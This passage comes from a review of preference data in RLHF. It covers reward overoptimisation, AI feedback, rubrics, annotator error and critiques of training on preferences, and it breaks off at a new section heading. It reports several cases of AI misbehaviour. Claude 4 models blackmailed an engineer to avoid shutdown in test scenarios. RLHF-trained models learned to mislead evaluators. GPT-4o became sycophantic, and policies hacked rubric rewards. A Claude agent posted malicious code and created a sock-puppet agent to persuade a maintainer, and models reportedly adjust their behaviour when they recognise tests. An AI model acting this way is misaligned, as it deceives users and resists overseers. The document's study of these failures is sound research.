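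Gao and colleagues' results partly support putting reward models first. Larger reward models had a smaller *b* and could withstand more optimisation. But the KL penalty, the standard algorithmic safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

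They also varied the amount of preference data, and these results support the data-first side. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same pairs changed nothing, while training once on four times as many pairs helped substantially. Above that minimum, reward models that predicted held-out labels equally well also seemed to withstand optimisation equally well, which is weak evidence that model size and data can substitute for each other.

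However, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment measured how far the reward model departed from the labels but could not detect whether people's labels reflect what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as the study's main limitation.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in RL also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the gold score. Correcting for response length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

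Collecting new labels partway through training should help. If a developer splits the same total distance into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of *b* × *d* × ln *k*, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69*bd*. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant and that the distances covered in each round sum to the total.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated rounds in AlpacaFarm, a simulated setting. Overoptimisation tended to fall from round to round, and the gains shrank, broadly in line with the formula. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable but left less room to optimise, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. New labels therefore corrected the reward model but did not always correct an overoptimised policy,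 so their value depended partly on the policy's starting point.

### How data and optimisation limit each other

Huang and colleagues found that an algorithm's performance can depend heavily on the dataset. They trained the same Llama 3 model with DPO and with SimPO, a relative of DPO that does not use the frozen starting model. With MultiPref as the training data, SimPO reached a raw win rate of 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 39.5% for DPO. With HelpSteer2, SimPO reached only 12.3% and DPO 29.0%, both below the model's 31.6% before this training. A developer who tested only on MultiPref would have chosen SimPO, even though it did far worse than DPO on HelpSteer2.

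Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a more general dependence. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. To see why, imagine that the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution. With *M* comparisons, a developer learns about at most 2*M* responses, and can do no better than pick the best of them. A KL limit of *K* allows a choice of about the best in e^*K*. Whichever limit is tighter determines the gain. If *K* is the tighter one, new labels add little until the policy can move further. If the data are, further optimisation adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. Better data and stronger optimisation are then complements, and the useful investment is whichever relieves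 the current limit. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising *K* by only about 2.3.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on them. The predicted curve fit closely, and it still fit well when random noise changed about a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fit about as well in several tests, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly. The best of a million draws from a normal distribution averages about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of a thousand.

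Buying more comparisons of the same kind therefore has little effect, which supports the case for algorithms. This is weaker evidence against collecting better data, because the theory covers only pairs that a developer picks before seeing any results. Aouad and colleagues leave open how much more a developer could gain by using earlier labels to decide which pairs to collect next.

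## The case for replacing most human comparisons

If more comparisons of the same kind add little, a developer can spend the money on other training signals. A language model can label answers according to written principles or grade them against a list of criteria. A program can test whether code runs or a sum is right. The developer can also train the model on text that explains the values it should have. Proponents of replacing most human comparisons want these methods to supply most of the training signal, while people set the aims and judge what the other methods can't.

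Developers have already moved partly in this direction. Much of the money they spend on human data goes to rubrics and practice environments, and Anthropic's own account of training Claude gives comparisons a small role. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes three main ingredients: documents about Claude's intended values, example answers that apply those values to hard questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. It also mentions that Anthropic uses a preference model (another name for a reward model) for RLHF, so comparisons have not disappeared.

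### Principles in place of labels

The best-known early version is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. The researchers started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would readily explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They asked it to criticise its answer and then rewrite it, using a written principle each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers.

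The next stage was ordinary RLHF, except that a second model, the feedback model, compared the answers to harmful prompts. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the feedback model read both along with one of 16 principles picked at random. Under one principle, the better answer was the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Each label recorded the probability the feedback model gave to each answer, such as 70% for the first, and these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers then trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so AI supplied 57% of the labels.

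When the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering, it became more accurate, but its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% label corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, while a 60% label corresponds to 0.41. Someone still has to decide how strongly an AI label should count, and the researchers chose this range by trying several.

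Principles are easier to inspect and change than labels. Anyone can read a set of principles that is 16 sentences long, but nobody can tell what tens of thousands of choices favour overall by reading through them. In an earlier Anthropic project, annotators had rewarded evasive answers to sensitive questions, and the model learned to say that it couldn't answer. Correcting this with human labels means collecting new ones, whereas with AI feedback a developer can edit the principles and run the labelling again.

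Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels about harm. The comparison was not quite fair, though, because the model trained on human labels was tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic had asked the original annotators to choose the more harmless answer, but it told the people judging the final models to prefer answers that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless. After too much training, the new assistant also added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

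### Rubrics and automatic tests

A constitution covers every prompt, whereas a rubric usually covers one. In the common recipe that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, an AI judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted fraction that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c_j* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w_j* is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about other drugs and 2 for a kind tone. An answer with the right dose and a kind tone but no warning scores 0.7. Unlike a comparison, a rubric lets developers see which criteria the answer missed.

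A checkable reward is the simplest case. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats it as a rubric with a single criterion that a program can test, such as whether an answer matches the known solution or code passes its unit tests. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This needs no annotator, and no reward model whose scores could go out of date as the policy changes. But it works only where a correct answer exists and a program can recognise it. It also checks only the result, so a proof that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets the full reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that got better results by combining automatic tests for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions than by using either alone.

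Programs can also help label preference pairs. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a dataset called Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers insert bugs into programs and pair each broken version with a corrected one, so they know which is better without asking anyone. They also remove giveaways, such as comments that mention the error, because a reward model could learn to rely on them.

Rubrics are easier to exploit than automatic tests. The judge may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines omissions, using a medical model trained with a strong judge. Three frontier models compared its answers with those of the model it started from. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Some of the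 difference may come from the AI judges' own biases, but a reversal this large suggests that training improved what the rubric listed at the expense of what it left out.

*Rubric Dropout* proposes scoring each step of training on a random part of the rubric, which makes it harder for the policy to score well with a fixed template. This cannot help with a criterion that the rubric omits. A holistic human comparison gives no reasons, but it lets an annotator reject an answer for a fault that no one had thought to list.

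### Training on explanations

Developers can use principles, rubrics and tests to score answers, but they can also try to teach a model why they want certain answers. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's plays a crucial role in training.

Kutasov and colleagues use such a document before the usual fine-tuning. They train the model on AI-written articles about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. These texts look like pretraining data and contain no chats. The researchers wanted to stop Claude 4 models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which the models sometimes did in fictional test scenarios. They attribute this behavior largely to a gap in the preference data and other safety training, which consisted almost entirely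 of chats, while the scenarios gave the model tools and let it act. In one experiment, the articles and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning.

They also tested whether reasons matter more than examples. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations like those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the RLHF preference model worked even less well. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. The most efficient dataset was quite unlike the tests and contained conversations in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations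 worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the tests.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of training can be fragile. They taught models a fictional charter for assigning trading ships, using documents alone. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

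The documents also helped only partly with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When fine-tuning included examples of five of the charter's seven rules, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic followed its documents with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, which supported the documents, whereas Baines and colleagues used later training that was ambiguous or worked against them. They also warn that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones they tested. Still, if comparisons behave like their fine-tuning examples, explanations can fill a gap in the preference data but cannot override preference data that conflict with them. A developer who relied on written values would then have more reason to clean the remaining labels.

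OpenAI is trying something similar. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises the Spec around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. The stated reason is that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules, admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and said it was testing new training methods to teach the values.

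Such a document has to settle hard cases to be of much use in training. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither a reader nor a model learns what to do when values conflict. Human judgments on hard cases could provide that guidance.

### Data and human data

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the quality and diversity of training data are crucial. When they left out one step, in which Claude rewrote its draft advice to fit the constitution better, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. This appears to strongly support putting data first, although AI models wrote the conversations, and people's part was to write the constitution and design the procedure.

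The claim that data matter is separate from the claim that human data matter. Yeh and colleagues, who argued for a data-first approach, count AI feedback as data alongside human feedback, so someone could accept nearly all of their argument and still buy no more human labels. To show that human data matter, an experiment has to keep the prompts and responses the same and change only who labels them.

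Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran that experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took public datasets for summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small policy. People rated about 2,000 sets of responses, with three raters for each set.

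| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model accuracy on human labels, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model accuracy on human labels, helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model accuracy on human labels, harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

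In direct comparisons, people had no significant preference between the two policies for summaries or helpful dialogue. On harmlessness, where the starting model scored 64%, the policy trained on AI labels did clearly better. That gap may reflect poor human labels as much as good AI labels, because the human labels came from the same Anthropic collection in which Pan and colleagues flagged many labels as suspect.

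The AI labeller was much larger than the policy, so the policy might have improved only because the labeller was more capable. But when Lee and colleagues used a labeller the same size as the policy, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. They also had the small labeller score each new response directly during training, with no reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length, to those from a policy trained with a reward model based on the same labeller's preferences. Direct scoring requires a judgment of every new response, which would be too expensive with human labellers.

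These were easy tasks by the standards of 2026, and the experiment cannot show whether AI labels would match human ones on harder tasks such as legal advice. Newer evidence mostly supports the experiment's finding. In a 2026 survey of the field, Liu and colleagues judge that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Yeh and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which feedback from weak language models rivalled or exceeded full human annotation. Developers have also trained strong models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI labels.

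### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure covers having GPT-4 read each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, at 2023 prices. The human figure is based on Google Cloud's price for annotating text, applied to 304 words, and excludes the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts. As a rougher rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a human comparison at $2 to $5 and an AI one at about a tenth of that, with the AI agreeing with people 85–90% of the time.

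At a tenth of the price, AI labels can be cheaper to train on than human labels even if they contain more errors. Suppose AI labels are wrong 25% of the time and human labels 15%, and all the errors are random. By the formula for robust DPO, it would take 4 AI labels, or about 2 human labels, to replace each perfect label in training. At Lee and colleagues' prices, the AI labels would cost about a sixth as much as the human labels for the same result.

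Rubrics are expensive to write, but each one can score any number of answers to its prompt, while a human comparison covers only two.

### Where AI judges still need people

Developers use human labels to choose and test AI judges. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of prompting PaLM 2 and kept the one whose labels best matched people's on a few thousand human-labelled pairs per task. Small differences in agreement affected the quality of the results. Labels from one prompt matched people's 78.0% of the time and labels from another 76.1%, and when people compared the resulting summaries, they preferred those from the first prompt 59% of the time.

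More recent projects also rely on human work. The AI judges in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) followed the human annotators' guidelines, and *RightDiff* trains a judge partly on human-verified pairs and discards AI-written judgments that contradict the dataset's label. Most of the reward model benchmarks listed in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) take their answers from people, through votes by several annotators, single choices or upvotes. Replacing human labels in training therefore makes the remaining ones more important, because errors in them can affect which judge is chosen and, through it, every label the judge produces.

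The cost calculation also assumed random errors, but AI judges make systematic ones. When researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model still picked the one in the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest. Averaging over both orders largely corrects this bias because it is easy to define. A bias toward flattery is harder to cancel out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the weaknesses of AI judges that policies learn to exploit.

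Collecting more labels from a biased judge doesn't reduce the bias. If a judge picks the more flattering answer 60% of the time and people would pick it 45% of the time, 100 labels estimate the judge's rate to within about 5 points and 10,000 to within half a point, but both estimates centre on 60% rather than 45%. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A majority of five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time is right 94% of the time, but if all five make identical errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges built from different prompts or models may in practice be near-copies.

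A developer can use a modest number of human labels to measure the bias and correct for it. For instance, if people and the judge both label 1,000 pairs, the developer can estimate the 15-point difference on flattering answers and adjust all the other AI labels for it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that using human labels to correct AI ones trains better models than pooling the two. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues, who pooled them, saw no improvement over human labels alone.

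Some aims have no automatic check. A rubric can include whether a condolence message is tactful, but the AI judge's verdict is one more opinion, which a developer can test only by asking people. On contested political or moral questions, an AI label reflects one side's view without showing whose it is. OpenAI still pays contractors, through Project Lily, to judge warmth and flattery, even though it has some of the most capable AI judges available.

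### Sending each pair to a person or a model

If human labels are worth their price only on some pairs, a developer needs a way to pick those pairs. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used MultiPref, a dataset whose pairs have both human and AI labels. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mixture of the two, then searched for the mixture with the best prediction. That mixture produced better reward models than either human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex.

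A simpler rule is to let the AI judge label the pairs it is confident about and escalate the rest. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* describes one such method, Cascaded Selective Evaluation, which aims to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. However, confidence is a poor guide to shared biases, since a judge can be confident in a wrong label. A developer would also need to send people a random sample of the confident cases.

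Companies already use routers for other kinds of labelling. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one for e-commerce. It gives easy items to a model for a quick answer, harder ones to a model that reasons first, and those that neither handles reliably to human reviewers. The developer sets a budget for human review and tracks how accuracy changes with it. The system counts the reviewers' answers as correct, even though a router that works well will send them many of the cases they judge least consistently. The paper acknowledges that people disagree and contradict themselves, especially on subjective rules.

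## The case that human judgment is too weak a foundation

AI judges, rubrics and routers all depend on people's answers at some point, if only to choose the judge or settle the hardest cases. Critics of preference data argue that people cannot judge work they cannot check and, separately, that preferences are the wrong thing to train on even when people judge well.

Suppose a patient asks whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol. An annotator who knows no pharmacology may choose a confident, wrong answer. Another may know the right answer but still prefer an answer that tells the patient what they hope to hear. Checking a reference book would correct the first annotator's label but not the second's.

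### Approving what looks right

Annotators sometimes can't see enough to judge what a system is doing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot hand that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only flat images, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object. A second camera angle would probably have shown them the difference.

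Annotators can miss mistakes in a text even when they can see all of it. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, despite having unlimited time.

Annotators can miss merits as well as faults. In an example from the same paper, annotators always recognise that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but they notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it at 0. They therefore choose A in 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.41 higher than B, even though B's average rating, with the zeros included, is 4 compared with 1 for A.

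Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. They used PPO to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The reading model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers then gave 35 people hired through Upwork three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

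The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of answers with supporting arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who usually wrote two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the verdicts of different students.

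| Human judgments, before and after RLHF | Reading, judgments of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

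These errors would make new labels much less useful. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and people approve 80% of the correct ones. With the error rates from the Chatbot Arena version, 63% of the approved answers would be correct before RLHF, but only 53% afterwards, barely more than the 50% expected if people approved answers at random.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments for wrong answers consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their few tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being lazy.

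The study used two models with 7 billion parameters, short time limits and only ten students, and its programming reward was a simulation of human judgment. It therefore cannot establish how large the effect is in current systems. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the effect came from models exploiting the gap between being correct and earning approval, not from reinforcement learning by itself.

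Models can exploit the same gap through sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Earlier studies that Wen and colleagues review found that people approve flawed answers that are sycophantic, assertive or long. But preference labels are not its only source. Casper and colleagues note that pretrained models can be sycophantic before any RLHF, and that the problem can worsen as models grow. RLHF amplifies sycophancy in some cases, though in 2023 they thought it was unclear how much RLHF contributed.

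### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

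A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a plain one, while user ratings score it 0.9 higher. If user ratings have 10% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.18 lower overall. If their weight rises to 30% and the ratings stay the same, it scores 0.06 higher, and training starts to encourage flattery.

OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The same kind of judgment had helped to train the model, so the user test was poorly suited to catching the fault.

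OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of the causes, so the episode is not a clean experiment. It supports both objections to preference data. Some users may have mistaken agreement for good advice. Others may have accurately reported that they enjoyed the answer, in which case OpenAI was training on the wrong thing. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to revise how it collected feedback and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

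Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects worse from more capable models. In November 2026 he gave a series of lectures in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both researchers called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it gives a model an incentive to score highly instead of teaching it to help people. Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. It then created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

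In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. That forecast also depends on how quickly capabilities grow and whether governments intervene, so it does not measure how badly RLHF works. His argument about high scores does not depend on the forecast being right.

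### Preferences as the wrong target

Even if annotators could check everything, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues would still object to making a model satisfy the annotators' preferences. Their paper, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), criticises four linked assumptions: that people's choices maximise a score, that rational agents must do the same, that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

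RLHF makes the assumption about choices through the Bradley-Terry model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a general form, Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses better options more often but makes random mistakes. With two options, Boltzmann rationality is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference between the scores multiplied by *k*, a reliability parameter that some developers estimate for each annotator.

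But people's mistakes are not all random. The wording of a question, for example, can shift everyone's answers in the same direction. Choices alone also can't show which answers reflect what people want and which are mistakes. Reversing the signs of *k* and of every score leaves each probability unchanged, so the same choices fit both someone who usually picks what they want and someone who usually picks what they don't. Developers rule out the second reading by assuming that *k* is positive. They need further assumptions to tell subtler biases from real preferences.

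Scoring options also assumes that any two can be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If the two had exactly equal scores, a slightly higher salary in the new country would be enough to make moving the better choice, but many people would still be torn. A reward model trained on an even split of choices between the two would give them the same score.

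Choices also leave out people's reasons, as the earlier example of a wrong dose and a cold tone showed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values such as honesty and helpfulness, and weigh those values differently depending on the situation. They suggest modelling this in three steps: evaluating each option on each value, combining the evaluations where possible, and deciding. A dataset that recorded separate judgments of honesty and warmth would fit this model better than one that recorded only the preferred response.

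The assumption about rationality comes from expected utility theory, in which a rational agent acts to maximise its average score over the possible outcomes. Its defenders argue that anyone whose preferences don't fit a single score can end up accepting a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can avoid this while leaving some options unranked, provided it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. They add that the theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which ones are worth having.

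Maximising one score can also be dangerous, because an assistant that maximises its total reward over many conversations has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. More accurate ratings of each answer would not remove this incentive, which comes from adding up the rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing assistants that optimise within a task but have no preference about which task they are given.

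Serving one person is difficult because preferences change. Some changes come from learning or reflection, and an assistant can try to estimate what the person would want if better informed. But people also adapt to oppressive or addictive circumstances, and their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if preferences form partly through interaction with an AI, satisfying them can't show whether the system respects people or has shaped what they want. For example, a chatbot's ratings could keep rising because it had taught users to expect praise.

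Combining many people's preferences is harder when they disagree about values, but even a near-unanimous answer can mislead if the question was wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. This is evidence about what users would enjoy, but it does not settle whether the model should generate the stories, since the copyright holders also have a claim.

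Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected by each AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, and align the system with those. A good assistant, for instance, would respect the user's values and admit when a choice has no clear best answer, without manipulating the user or harming others. They present this as a research agenda and say their brief arguments are not meant to be decisive. They also accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort.

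This critique leaves an important role for human data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as evidence about values and standards because, they point out, RLHF annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally would enjoy it. A developer who agrees would ask annotators different questions and explain the standard more carefully, but would still need their answers. Checking also remains a problem, because someone has to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and a persuasive answer can mislead that person too.

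### What better collection could fix

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF and class 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental. A problem is fundamental if overcoming it fully would require a method that no longer counts as RLHF. Developers may still be able to reduce it. The reasons given for each classification help to show where better collection could make a difference:

| Problem | Class | What better collection could do |
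|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative, biased or malicious evaluators | Tractable | Improve selection, training and checks |
| Careless mistakes | Tractable | Improve working conditions and recheck labels |
| Evaluators see less than the model does | Tractable | Show them the missing information |
| Examples unlike real use | Tractable | Sample real requests, with extra difficult ones |
| People cannot judge very hard tasks | Fundamental | Extend the range of tasks they can judge |
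| Models can mislead people | Fundamental | Teach evaluators to catch known tricks |
| Reward models generalise badly from correct labels | Fundamental | Cover more kinds of response |
| Capable models may seek power | Fundamental | Very little |

Ten of the 23 problems concern human feedback, and six of those are tractable, so there is a lot that better collection could improve. It can also help with some problems elsewhere in training, such as a reward model that has become inaccurate as the policy changes.

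Casper and colleagues' list of ten fundamental problems makes the case against preference data look stronger than it is, because some of them also apply to other methods. One is the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, which rubrics and written explanations also face. Another is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, which they call a limitation of AI alignment in general. Two others best support the claim that human judgment is too weak: people can't evaluate very hard tasks, and models can mislead them. Because of such problems, Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safety measures that fail in different ways.

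### Helping people judge

Defenders of preference data reply that an annotator with three minutes and no help is a poor test of human judgment. Developers can give annotators more time, better tools, expert colleagues or AI assistance. If these improve the labels, part of the problem lies in how developers collect human judgments, and they could reduce it by spending more on collection.

In the reading task, each correct answer combined the separate judgments of three to five people who had no time limit. A single reader with three minutes disagreed with the combined answer on about 41–43% of the model's outputs, even before RLHF. A different way of collecting judgments could therefore reverse a large share of the labels. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the correct answers also came from several people instead of one, and those people hadn't seen a model's argument.

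A developer who removed the time limit on human judgments could still train a misleading model. One of the reward models was trained on judgments of arguments by people who also had no time limit, yet the resulting policy produced the largest rise in wrong verdicts, from 42.9% to 58.5%. The reward model may have learned imperfectly from good judgments, or the people may themselves have favored persuasive arguments.

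Tools help most when they make an answer checkable. The students wrote a few simple tests per program, while the full test sets averaged 34 per program and exposed errors the students missed. A tool that suggested harder tests would let annotators check more of the behaviour that matters. Expertise can help with behaviour that no test covers. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update even though ratings from ordinary users looked good. OpenAI has since promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour.

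AI systems can also help annotators by splitting a task into parts, generating test cases, criticising an answer or debating another model. Wen and colleagues warn that most studies of these methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, though they mention one exception, a 2022 study of AI-written critiques by Saunders and colleagues. A critique can point out a mistake that a person would have missed but can then confirm, such as a quotation that isn't in the passage. It is less useful when the person can't tell whether the critique is right. The annotator then has two persuasive texts to judge instead of one, and both may be wrong if the critic and the policy tend to miss the same errors.

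Christiano seems to accept part of this reply. According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Better judging also can't correct behaviour that annotators never see. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in one of his lectures that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. If a model behaves well whenever it expects a person to check, even a perfect judge will approve of the behaviour they see.

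The hardest case is when neither the annotator nor any available tool can distinguish a good answer from a persuasive one. The labels then measure persuasiveness rather than correctness, and neither more labels nor a robust loss will fix this. Having the same annotators evaluate the finished model would not reveal the problem, because the kinds of answers that misled them in training would mislead them again.

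A developer could let annotators mark such pairs as impossible to judge, then leave them out or send them to someone better able to judge them. That works only if annotators know when they can't judge a pair. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers more often declared themselves 100% confident in wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. The programming students were more cautious and mostly reported confidence no higher than 75%, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

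## How much the choice of preference data changes the trained model

All sides agree that preference data matter, but they disagree about how much the data matter compared with the algorithm, the reward model and everything else a developer could work on.

### One model and fourteen datasets

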